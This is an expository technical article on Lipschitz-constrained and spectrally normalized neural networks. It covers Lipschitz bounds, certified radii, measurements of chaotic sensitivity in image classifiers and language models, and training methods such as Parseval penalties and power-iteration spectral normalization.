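# Lipschitz-constrained and spectrally normalized networks as a way to build analyzable AI models

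## What does it mean to bound a network's sensitivity, and why might that make it analyzable?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixel values of a photograph into a score for each object the photograph might show. Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights learned in training, adds a constant vector, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A Lipschitz-constrained network is a neural network whose design or training limits how far the output can move when the input moves by a given distance.

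*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in such networks to adversarial examples, which two research groups described in 2013 and 2014. These are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to change a classifier's answer. To find the cause, one of the groups calculated upper limits on how much the network's layers could magnify a disturbance, and found that the limits were very large. Two early methods for keeping them small were Parseval networks (2017) and spectral normalization (2018). The first motive was robustness. A further hope is that the same limit would make a network analyzable, meaning that people could work out what it computes and have grounds to trust their account.

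### The Lipschitz constant

Any such limit depends on how one measures distance. A norm is a rule that assigns a length to a vector. The Euclidean norm, the usual choice in this literature, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The maximum norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. The same change can have very different lengths under the two norms. For example, a 32-by-32-pixel colour image holds 3,072 numbers, and adding 0.01 to each is a change of 0.01 in the maximum norm but about 0.55 in the Euclidean norm.

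A function f satisfies a Lipschitz condition if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. A single bad pair of inputs can make the constant large, even if the function behaves well everywhere else. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on the constant, and it may be far above the true value. Researchers nearly always work with a bound because no known algorithm for computing the exact constant stays feasible as networks grow. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. A bounded network is one whose design or training enforces a bound chosen in advance.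 If that bound is 1, the network never increases the distance between two inputs and is called 1-Lipschitz.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is easy to find. It is the spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The matrix maps the sphere of vectors of length one to an ellipsoid. The half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes are the matrix's singular values, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. For example, the matrix diag(2, 0.5) doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, so its singular values are 2 and 0.5 and its spectral norm is 2. The layer's bias does not affect the constant because it cancels when one compares two inputs. ReLU and most other common nonlinear functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so they never move two inputs farther apart.

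Close to any one input, a network behaves almost like a matrix. That matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its spectral norm is the network's local sensitivity, the most the network can stretch a very small change at that point. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value of this norm over all inputs, and it can be much larger than the local sensitivity at a given input. For example, tanh(10x) climbs from about −1 to about 1 in a narrow band around zero and is nearly flat elsewhere. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, which is its local sensitivity at x = 0, but its local sensitivity at x = 2 is almost zero, so checking the slope only there would miss the steep region.

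### What happens when layers are stacked

Suppose one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂. Two inputs a distance d apart are at most L₁d apart after the first layer and at most L₂L₁d apart after the second. By the same argument, the product of the layers' bounds is a bound for a stack of any depth. This rule makes it practical to build bounded networks because a designer can control each layer separately. For example, a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth.

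The rule can also be extremely loose. Suppose a network has two-dimensional linear layers that alternate between diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2). Every layer has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4 for one pair of layers and 4⁵⁰, about 10³⁰, for fifty pairs. But each pair doubles one coordinate and then halves it, and does the reverse to the other, so it leaves every vector unchanged. The true constant for fifty pairs is therefore 1, which makes the bound of 10³⁰ correct but useless.

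The product bound doesn't account for direction, so it is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most, all the way through the network. Scaman and Virmaux calculated the resulting error in an idealized case, with wide layers that each stretch strongly in a single random direction. There, each nonlinear step reduces the true stretch by a factor of about π, which makes the product bound for five layers roughly 100 times too high. The gap can be larger in trained networks. For a ten-layer network with only two inputs, where a fine grid search comes close to the true constant, Scaman and Virmaux found a value of about 17. The product bound was 19,248, and their own refinement lowered it only to 2,463.

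The gap becomes much larger on large image models. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained ResNet50, a fifty-layer classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They computed the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm over a sample of the photographs, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh think the true constant is close to the lower bound, at least for inputs that resemble the data. To check this on the smaller ResNet18, they blended the thousand images with the highest Jacobian norms into new ones, looking for even higher norms. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. This is decent evidence about photograph-like inputs, but it proves nothing about inputs that nobody sampled, which a guarantee must also cover.

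In language models, training may widen the gap between this bound and the network's actual sensitivity. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reports that in Pythia, a family of open language models, training makes each layer stretch perturbations more, while the stretched directions of consecutive layers line up less. The product of the layers' norms increases with the stretching but doesn't account for the misalignment.

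Better estimates exist for small networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) casts the problem as a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization that solvers handle well, and reports bounds that nearly equal the true constant for networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) computes the constant exactly over a chosen region of inputs, and in its tests the error of the quick estimates grew as the networks got wider. Neither approach can reduce a constant that turns out to be large, which is why researchers prefer to build the bound in from the start.

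### Growth over depth

The Lipschitz constant is one number for a whole network. To see whether disturbances build up from layer to layer, researchers borrow a quantity from the study of chaotic systems such as weather. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treat the layer number as time and follow a small perturbation upward. If J(x) is the Jacobian from the input x to layer D, and σ(x) is its largest singular value, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

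λ(x) = (1/D) ln σ(x),

the average logarithmic growth per layer in the direction that grows fastest. A positive value means exponential growth, and chaotic sensitivity is the name for that.

Small differences in the exponent have large effects in a deep network. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each multiplies a perturbation by the same gain. At a gain of 0.9, the exponent is −0.105 and a perturbation of size 1 shrinks to about 0.00003. At a gain of 1.0, the exponent is zero and the perturbation keeps its size. At a gain of 1.1, the exponent is 0.095 and the perturbation grows to about 13,800, which is about 500 million times larger than at 0.9.

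In the classical theory the exponent is a limit over infinite time, and under general conditions it is the same for every starting point. A network has a fixed number of layers, between 6 and about 100 for the language models Farid has in mind, so only the finite-time version applies, and it varies with the input. An average over inputs cannot show that a network is free of chaotic sensitivity because, as Storm and colleagues point out, the average can be zero while some inputs have large positive exponents.

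In a 1-Lipschitz network, σ(x) can never exceed 1, so no input has a positive exponent at the final layer. But a zero exponent does not imply that each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. For example, the alternating stack above has an exponent of exactly zero, even though every layer has spectral norm 2 and the composition rule would allow an exponent of 0.69.

### From a bound to a guarantee

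For a classifier, a Lipschitz bound translates directly into a statement about which changes cannot matter. The classifier gives each class i a score Fᵢ(x) and picks the class y with the highest. Its margin M(x) is the distance from that score down to the runner-up. Now move the input by δ. If F has Lipschitz bound L, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The lead of y over a rival can shrink by more than that, because one score can fall while the other rises. The worst case divides the movement equally between the two, so that each shifts by L‖δ‖/√2 and the lead shrinks by √2·L‖δ‖. As long as this is less than the margin, y still wins. So the prediction cannot change within a distance of

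certified radius = M(x) / (L√2).

If the top two scores are 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7, and with L = 1 the certified radius is 0.7/1.414, or about 0.49. If the best available bound is L = 10, the radius drops to about 0.049. Because L is known beforehand, calculating the radius takes only one run of the network. The certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same within the radius, even if that class is wrong. The usual measure of success is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some stated size.

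A large margin does not by itself show that a prediction is robust. Brau and colleagues plot the region around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, for two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so by the formula its Lipschitz constant is above 100. A 1-Lipschitz classifier certified a radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which by the formula required a margin of only 0.34. A Lipschitz bound can also be too large to be useful. For AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product bound of about 36 million, and with that bound a margin of 10 would certify a radius of two ten-millionths.

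The certified radius at an input depends only on the ratio of the output margin to the network's Lipschitz bound. Dividing all the network's scores by a million divides both the margin and the bound by a million, so every certified radius stays the same. Rescaling can therefore make any network with a finite bound 1-Lipschitz without making it more stable, and the label "1-Lipschitz" is not by itself evidence of stability. A bound is useful if it is small enough, relative to the distances between inputs and to the output margins, to rule out changes that someone cares about.

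### The argument for analyzability

The argument that a bound would also help people understand a network has five premises. It is a reconstruction from claims in separate lines of work and should not be attributed as a whole to any single author.

1. Deep networks amplify small differences. In an ordinary trained network, a small change to the input or to an internal activation grows as it passes through layers or through generated text.
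2. Amplification defeats approximate explanations. An account of the network that is slightly wrong somewhere becomes badly wrong about the output.
3. Constraints remove amplification. Spectral normalization, orthogonal layers (linear layers that preserve the length of every vector) and similar devices keep small differences small.
4. Capable models can satisfy the constraints, at a price in accuracy or computing power that developers could accept.
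5. What remains can be interpreted. Once small differences stay small, people can find out what the network computes.

The premise about amplification sounds the most like physics, and recent work on language models freely borrows physics terms such as "chaos". *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) describes a regime in which rounding errors in computer arithmetic make a model's outputs diverge. *Chaos in reason* (2026) presents measures of chaos as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts.

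*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a function f as a simpler function g that approximates it, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that computes g. On this view, an explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. Even if every layer is explained equally well, the error for the whole network depends on how much the layers amplify it. Suppose a researcher replaces each of 100 layers with a simpler stand-in that errs by at most 0.001, and each later layer multiplies the errors it receives by its gain. The total error at the output is then at most 0.01 if the gain is 0.9 and at most 0.1 if the gain is 1.0, but it can reach 138 if the gain is 1.1.

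Similar compounding has appeared in an experiment, though across a network's components rather than its layers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny single-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Gross and colleagues worked out how the models did this and used the explanation to write short proofs of a minimum accuracy. Running a model on every possible input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and recovered the full 99.92%. A proof that used part of the explanation needed about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Shorter proofs, at about 2²¹ operations, guaranteed 70% or less. The loss came from small leftovers in the weights that looked like noise. A proof must cover the case where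 leftovers in different components combine in the worst possible way, and Gross and colleagues report that this worst case can grow quickly even when the actual noise is slight. An informal explanation that only needs to be right on typical inputs can tolerate more noise.

The two premises about constraints belong together because removing amplification is trivial if the network doesn't have to be good at its task. A network that returns the same answer to every input, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of zero and so satisfies any Lipschitz constraint. The fourth premise is that the network also stays good at its task.

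The word "interpreted" in the last premise can mean at least three things. The first is knowing which changes to an input leave the output unchanged, which a certified radius provides. The second is explaining a single output, for instance with a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affected the result. The third and most ambitious is identifying the internal mechanism that produced the output. A network could do well on one of these and badly on the others, so each needs its own evidence.

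Rao proves that the complexity of explaining a Lipschitz function grows only polynomially as the allowed error shrinks, but exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A crude construction shows why. If each input lies between 0 and 1, we can divide the input space into small cubes and record one output value per cube. If L is the Lipschitz bound with the maximum norm on inputs, cubes with sides of 2δ/L keep the error within δ, and there are about (L/2δ)ᵈ of them for d inputs. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, that is 25 cubes for two inputs, almost ten million for ten inputs, and a number with more than 2,000 digits for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image. A smaller L reduces the base, L/2δ, but doesn't change the exponent, d. This table relies only on the function's bound, and a trained network may have structure that allows a far shorter description. Rao also shows that an explanation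 for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than a global one and still be accurate there.

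## Are trained deep networks chaotic?

The argument for analyzability starts from the premise that ordinary trained networks amplify small differences. People who call such networks chaotic may mean that perturbations grow from layer to layer in one run of the network (a forward pass), or from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next as a language model writes. Or they may only mean that an attacker can find a tiny change to the input that alters the output.

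Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a score that adds up the 3,072 numbers of a small colour image involves only one layer, so nothing can compound, yet raising every number by 0.01 raises the score by about 31. A language model that does not amplify disturbances within a forward pass could still write a different text if a tiny disturbance changes one word and the model continues from the new word.

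### What would count as chaos

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) illustrates chaos with a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Starting from 0.37, it gives 0.74, 0.48, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. Starting from 0.38, it gives 0.76, 0.52, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Measured around a circle on which 1 meets 0, the gap doubles at every step, from 0.01 to 0.32, so the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69. The gap can never exceed 0.5, so it soon stops growing, and by then the two sequences are no more alike than two with unrelated starting points.

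Plain doubling has the same exponent, but its behaviour is simple. After five steps, 0.37 and 0.38 become 11.84 and 12.16, and the second number is still about 2.7% larger than the first. Li (2018), in *Analysis on the Nonlinear Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, raises this problem for ReLU networks, whose activations can grow without limit. A positive exponent may then reflect only that growth, so Li tracks the direction of the activation vector and ignores its length. Li proves that suitable weights can still make the direction in a two-dimensional ReLU network arbitrarily sensitive to the input, and proves a similar result for the exponents of tanh networks. Li thus shows that chaotic weights exist, but not that training produces them. Li expects chaotic behaviour near some inputs because a classifier has to separate nearby inputs that belong to different classes.

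A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so only finite-time exponents apply to it. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) uses them for classifiers for this reason. Running a weather model for longer can show whether some growth was only a brief burst, but an 18-layer network has no further layers to check. Its exponent is positive whenever the network stretches some small change, even slightly.

A positive exponent at a single depth is therefore weak evidence of exponential growth. An exponent that stays about the same as networks get deeper would be better evidence, because each added layer would then multiply the total amplification by about the same factor. The exponent should also stay positive after discounting any growth in the activations themselves. Models that run the same block of layers many times are closer to the classical setting, but Farid lists their long-run behaviour as an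 open problem.

### Random networks before training

The best-established result about chaos in deep networks concerns networks that nobody has trained yet. As Farid recounts, Poole and colleagues showed in 2016 that a wide network with random weights can be in either of two regimes, order or chaos. Suppose each weight has variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs to the layer. Each layer then multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by about

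χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√Q* G)²].

Here φ′ is the slope of the nonlinear function φ, G is a standard Gaussian random variable, and Q* is the mean square value that the signals entering φ settle at after many layers. The first factor is the stretching by the weights, and the second is the average squared slope. Inputs draw together with depth if χ₁ is below 1 (the ordered regime) and separate if it is above 1 (the chaotic regime).

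In a tanh network with zero biases, for example, every signal shrinks towards zero if σ_w² is below 1. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero, so χ₁ equals σ_w² and the transition lies at σ_w² = 1. At σ_w² = 0.8, a hundred layers would shrink a squared distance by a factor of about five billion.

Both regimes are bad for training. In the ordered regime, a photograph of a cat and one of a truck produce almost the same activations, so the later layers can't tell them apart. In the chaotic regime, two nearly identical photographs of the same cat produce unrelated activations, so what the network learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. The training signal passes backwards through the same Jacobians, so it shrinks in the ordered regime and grows out of control in the chaotic one. Schoenholz and colleagues found that the depth to which information survives grows without limit as a network approaches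 the transition between the regimes, and that very deep networks are trainable only near it. Later researchers trained convolutional networks with 10,000 layers by setting the initial weights so that all the singular values of the input-output Jacobian were close to one.

Many modern networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. According to the summary in *Chaos in reason*, these connections soften the transition, so signals grow or decay polynomially with depth instead of exponentially.

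All of this theory describes networks at initialization. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, so a network that starts at the transition may not stay there.

### Image classifiers after training

Kent measured the sensitivity of simple convolutional classifiers with 2 to 64 layers, with and without training. For each input, Kent used five gradient steps to search for a small change that moved the output as far as possible, then divided the change in the output by the change in the input. The susceptibility ratio is the average of this quantity over many inputs and sizes of change. The table gives the ratios for the networks with 32 channels per layer. Each exponent is the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of layers.

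| Layers | Untrained: ratio | Untrained: exponent | Trained: ratio | Trained: exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.14 | 579 | 3.18 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.01 | 1,470 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 2.79 | 0.13 | 2,144 | 0.96 |
| 16 | 15.5 | 0.17 | 2,361 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 109 | 0.15 | 3,163 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 96 | 0.07 | 2,046 | 0.12 |

In the untrained networks, the exponent is fairly steady between 8 and 32 layers, as expected for exponential growth. In the trained networks, it falls by roughly half each time the depth doubles, because the total growth hardly changes. Judged by the exponent alone, the two-layer network would be the most chaotic of the trained networks.

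The same thing happens in residual networks. Kent's trained ResNet18 had a ratio of 781, or an exponent of 0.37 per layer. At that rate, the 152 layers of ResNet152 would amplify a perturbation by a factor of about 10²⁴, but Kent measured a ratio of 847. Kent describes the relationship between the ratio and depth in the trained convolutional networks as closer to logarithmic than exponential, and concedes that an exponential model is of limited use for the ResNets.

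Trained networks still have far higher ratios than untrained ones, but part of the difference comes from how Kent set up the measurement. Kent gave the untrained networks random noise and the trained ones photographs of food, so the comparison changes the inputs as well as the weights. Training can also raise a ratio just by making the output scores larger, which doesn't make a prediction easier to change. Kent also measured distance as the root mean square over all entries, not as the Euclidean norm. For an input of 150,000 numbers and an output of 101 scores, this choice multiplies the ratio by about 39, so a ratio of 781 would correspond to a Euclidean stretch of about 20.

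The ratio is better evidence about worst-case fragility. It correlated at −0.91 with accuracy under attacks of a fixed size, so networks with high ratios tended to be easier to fool. But a two-layer network with a ratio of 579 can be fragile without any build-up over many layers.

Where a network is sensitive matters too. Storm and colleagues trained fully connected networks to divide points in a plane into two classes and mapped the exponent at each point. In narrow networks, the large exponents formed ridges along the border between the classes. The output has to switch from −1 to +1 over a short distance there, so the network must be sensitive to classify the points correctly. The ridges disappeared in wider networks, which Storm and colleagues take as a sign that wider networks learn differently.

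*Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) also finds that ridges coincide with decision boundaries, this time in neural ODEs, which replace the stack of layers with a continuous flow. In one example, nearby points on the ridge moved apart in every direction. In another, they moved apart in one direction and drew together in the other. Both studies used problems small enough to plot, and their maps look more like outlines of where the classes meet than like chaos spread over the whole input space.

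### Language models, layer by layer

Farid measured exponents in two small Pythia models, one with 6 layers and 70 million parameters and one with 12 layers and 160 million. Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so Farid could follow the exponents from the random starting weights onwards. For eight prompts of 16 tokens each, Farid estimated the largest stretch of each layer's Jacobian and of the whole stack.

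Farid corrected for growth in the activations by subtracting the logarithm of that growth from the logarithm of each layer's stretch. During training, this relative exponent, averaged over the layers, rose from 0.75 to 2.32 in the smaller model and from 0.59 to 2.17 in the larger one. Relative to the activations, a typical layer about doubled the worst-case perturbation at the start of training and magnified it nine- or tenfold by the end.

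The stretched directions of consecutive layers are poorly aligned, so these stretches don't compound. If they did, the trained models would be extremely unstable. Farid measures this alignment by dividing the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch by the sum of the logarithms for the separate layers, so that perfect alignment gives 1. During training, this ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. The table converts Farid's averages into total factors, which are approximate because they come from rounded exponents.

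| Model | Product of the layers' stretches | Stretch of the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, untrained | 2,400 | 185 |
| 6 layers, trained | 200 million | 1,000 |
| 12 layers, untrained | 30,000 | 220 |
| 12 layers, trained | 50 trillion | 1,000 |

Training greatly increased the product but raised the actual stretch only about fivefold. The model with twice as many layers also had a total stretch of about 1,000, so the exponent of the whole stack was half as large, about 0.58 instead of 1.15. This matches the pattern in Kent's trained classifiers, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

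Even the factor of 1,000 overstates the danger, because the activations grow too. Farid's averages imply that the trained models' activations grow by a factor of a few hundred between the first layer and the last, so the worst-placed perturbation grows roughly tenfold or less relative to them. The output depends on this relative growth because a language model rescales its activations before it scores the candidates for the next token. Farid leaves open whether the same pattern holds in larger models.

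The gap between the two columns also shows how much the composition rule overestimates. Farid's products use each layer's Jacobian at the same inputs as the whole-stack measurement, so they already exclude layers' behaviour on other inputs. Even so, they are too high by a factor of about 200,000 for 6 layers and 50 billion for 12. A bound that covers every input is looser still, as Khromov and Singh's result for ResNet50 showed. A huge product bound is therefore poor evidence that a network is chaotic.

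Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, reach the much stronger conclusion that large language models are chaotic systems. In a 40-layer model from the Qwen family, they nudged a single entry of one token's activations at layers 10, 20, 30 and 39 and measured how much each entry of the next layer's output changed. They counted an entry as divergent if it changed by more than the nudge. In their example, the sentence "Cats are animals", most entries were convergent in the shallow layers and many were divergent in the deep layers.

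This experiment covers one layer at a time, so it can't show that perturbations keep growing. That limit matters because in Farid's Pythia results, every layer strongly stretched some perturbation but the whole stack did not. Li and colleagues also report that activations grow by about 8% per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. A perturbation that grew at the same rate would have an exponent of 0.075, and their method would classify it as divergent.

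Li and colleagues' other evidence is that the model's accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20% when they set the smallest 5% of activations in every layer to zero. That is a surprising loss for such a mild-looking change, and it is evidence that small activations matter. But they repeated the change in each of 40 layers, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show whether two nearby states separated exponentially. Accuracy could also fall this way if the damage from each layer simply added up.

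*Chaos in reason* takes a more direct approach, following one perturbation through the entire stack of a 28-layer reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The attention step, which passes information between tokens, and the feed-forward step, which processes each token separately, both had Jacobians with a spectral norm above 1 in every layer, so both could stretch a perturbation. Normalization, which rescales the activations, had a shrinking effect. Overall, the perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off through the middle of the network, and shrank in the last layers. The paper reports the same qualitative result for a second model, Phi-4-mini.

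Sustained exponential growth would have continued through the middle layers. The perturbation's size on the plateau was also almost exactly proportional to its initial size, with a fitted exponent of 0.993. So for perturbations this small, the network behaved much like a fixed matrix that magnifies some directions, as the Jacobian picture predicts.

### Language models, token by token

Generation is a more promising place to look for chaos because it can run for thousands of steps, and each step uses the output of the last as input. If the exponent were positive, an early error would grow exponentially over the text. Farid writes that nobody has measured this exponent for language models, but *Chaos in reason* claims to find the hallmarks of chaos in generated text.

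The experiments behind that claim started with small random changes to a prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. The model then generated its answer by greedy decoding, which always selects the highest-scoring token and so adds no randomness. In about 90% of the pairs, the original and perturbed runs at first produced exactly the same tokens. While they did, the difference between their hidden activations stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then the two runs produced different tokens at some step, and the distance between their activations jumped until it could grow no further.

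The physicists fitted exponential curves to the distances, but the fits were mostly poor. They acknowledge that they can't robustly estimate a global exponent because tokens are discrete. Farid's statement therefore still holds. *Chaos in reason* documents sensitive dependence in a broader sense, where a tiny change to the prompt can eventually lead to a very different answer.

A threshold could produce the same behaviour without any exponential growth. Suppose the two highest-scoring candidates for the next token sometimes have almost equal scores. A small disturbance changes which one is chosen only when the gap between their scores is smaller than the disturbance. If very small gaps of all sizes are about equally common, halving the disturbance halves the chance of a change at each token, and so doubles the expected wait before the first change. If the disturbance instead grows exponentially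 at rate λ per token, it needs about ln(1/δ)/λ tokens to grow from size δ to size one, so halving δ adds only (ln 2)/λ tokens to the wait, or about 7 tokens if λ is 0.1. Measuring the wait for disturbances of several sizes could distinguish the two explanations.

One experiment in *Chaos in reason* fits the threshold explanation rather well. The physicists limited how many recent tokens the model could attend to. With very short windows, the two runs diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they never diverged, because the model wrote the same tokens in both runs until the perturbed prompt had left the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay. If the disturbance had been growing on its own, its traces in the newer tokens' activations should have been enough to make the runs diverge at the intermediate lengths too.

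*Chaos in reason* also presents evidence from the shape of the trajectories. The activations stay within bounds, briefly return close to earlier states, and in the last layer seem to lie on a set of much lower dimension than the surrounding space. Classical chaotic systems have these features too. But the estimated dimension depends on the distance measure used, and the study treats it only as a sign of structure.

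Some greedy generation is not chaotic in the long run. Farid let GPT-2 and the 12-layer Pythia model continue 40 prompts each for 320 tokens. In both models, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop that repeated the same passage. Such a loop is a periodic orbit, and it becomes harder to disturb as it continues. In GPT-2, the typical smallest gap between the scores of the loop's next token and the runner-up rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth. These are small, old models, and newer ones may behave differently. Farid's single test of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, produced no exact loops, although at a low temperature the model kept returning to the same step with slight rephrasings until it reached its length limit. Temperature sets how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at higher temperatures most differences between two runs come from the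 random draws rather than from chaos.

Farid describes work by Jones (2026), who made generation a continuous process by feeding the average embedding of the predicted tokens back into the model instead of picking one token. Depending on the temperature, the process settled into periodic orbits or became chaotic, with positive finite-time exponents. So the underlying network can support chaos when run this way. Ordinary generation rounds every prediction to a single token, which erases small differences at most steps and magnifies them at a few.

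### Rounding errors

Rounding disturbs every model's computation in ordinary use. Many models compute with 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.0005 apart between 0.5 and 1 and about 0.001 apart just above 1. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. For example, adding 0.0004 to 1 gives 1 after rounding, and adding another 0.0004 gives 1 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0008, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.001.

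A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, for instance because it is handling a different number of requests at once. *Chaos in reason* cites a 2025 report by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that these batching effects and floating-point rounding can change a model's output. A model may therefore answer the same prompt differently even with greedy decoding.

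The measurements in *Chaos in reason* suggest how rounding errors can change a model's output. As the perturbations got smaller, the differences in the middle layers shrank in proportion until they reached a floor that matched the spacing of 16-bit numbers. The perturbations that changed the model's answers had sizes between 0.00025 and 0.0005. These sizes are only loosely comparable to the spacing, because they measure a whole change in the embeddings and the spacing applies to single activations. Still, rounding errors seem large enough to have the same effect, where the text stays identical until two possible next tokens are nearly tied and the model switches from one to the other.

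A bound on the forward pass would limit how far rounding errors can move the scores, but it can't rule out near-ties, so the text might still vary. Developers can deal with the rounding more simply by fixing the order of every operation, so that the same prompt always produces the same text on the same hardware. This leaves the network as sensitive as before.

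## How is sensitivity bounded by construction?

Multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network, so a designer only has to bound each layer. But training keeps changing the weights. At each step, an optimizer computes the gradient of the loss, which measures the network's errors, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary steps don't limit a weight matrix's spectral norm, so it can grow during training.

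Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they act:

- A penalty in the loss makes forbidden weights costly, so training tends to avoid them.
- A parameterization lets the optimizer change a set of free numbers, and a formula turns any values of these numbers into allowed weights.
- A manifold optimizer starts from allowed weights and moves only along the curved surface (the manifold) that the allowed weights form.

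A penalty enforces the constraint only approximately. The other two can enforce it exactly, provided that the formulas use exact arithmetic.

### A penalty on the weights

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, tried to keep every hidden layer's weight matrix W close to orthogonal. A square matrix is orthogonal if WᵀW equals the identity matrix I, or equivalently if all its singular values equal one. Their penalty measures the distance from that condition:

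(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where β sets its strength. Minimizing the penalty fully after each update would be slow, so they take one extra step instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The matrix WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, but its singular values are the cubes of W's. The extra step therefore turns each singular value σ into (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.1, it changes diag(2, 0.5) to about diag(1.4, 0.54), which is closer to the identity but still stretches some vectors by 40%. Repeating the step would bring the singular values close to 1. With β = 0.5, a singular value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the next ordinary update moves the weights away from orthogonality again, so a Parseval network is only approximately orthogonal. Its last layer has no orthogonality constraint, only weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Anyone who needs a valid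 bound has to calculate it after training.

Giving each row of the matrix length one doesn't prevent the matrix from lengthening vectors, because rows can point the same way. A matrix with two rows equal to (1, 0) sends the vector (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is √2 times as long. With more identical rows, the stretch would be larger.

A residual block adds its input x to a function of x. Even if that function is 1-Lipschitz, each part of the sum can change by as much as the distance between two inputs, so the block's bound is 2. Fifty such blocks have a product bound of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Cisse and colleagues replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are learned, non-negative and add up to one. This keeps the bound at 1 but scales down both parts.

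### Spectral normalization

In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) limit sensitivity to stabilize training rather than to improve robustness. A generative adversarial network trains two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training can become unstable if the discriminator's output changes too sharply with its input, so Miyato and colleagues divide each of the discriminator's weight matrices by its spectral norm.

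Computing the spectral norm exactly at every training step would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration. Each layer keeps a vector u, which starts out random. A training step then goes as follows:

1. Multiply u by Wᵀ and rescale the result to length one. Call this vector v.
2. Multiply v by W. The length of the result is the estimate of the spectral norm. Rescale the result to length one and store it as the new u.
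3. Divide W by the estimate, and run the network with the divided matrix.
4. Compute the gradient, taking the division into account, and update the original W.

The method works because each round enlarges the component of u along the most-stretched direction more than any other component. For example, if W = diag(2, 0.5) and u starts at (0.6, 0.8), the first round gives v ≈ (0.949, 0.316) and an estimate of 1.904. The second round gives 1.9996, close to the true value of 2.

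Each training step starts from the previous step's u, which still points in almost the right direction because a single update barely changes W. One round would be too few if every step started afresh, but with this reuse, Miyato and colleagues found that one round per step was enough for their purpose. In a discriminator with seven convolutional layers, the normalized layers' spectral norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of one, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. If all seven norms were 1.05, their product would be 1.41.

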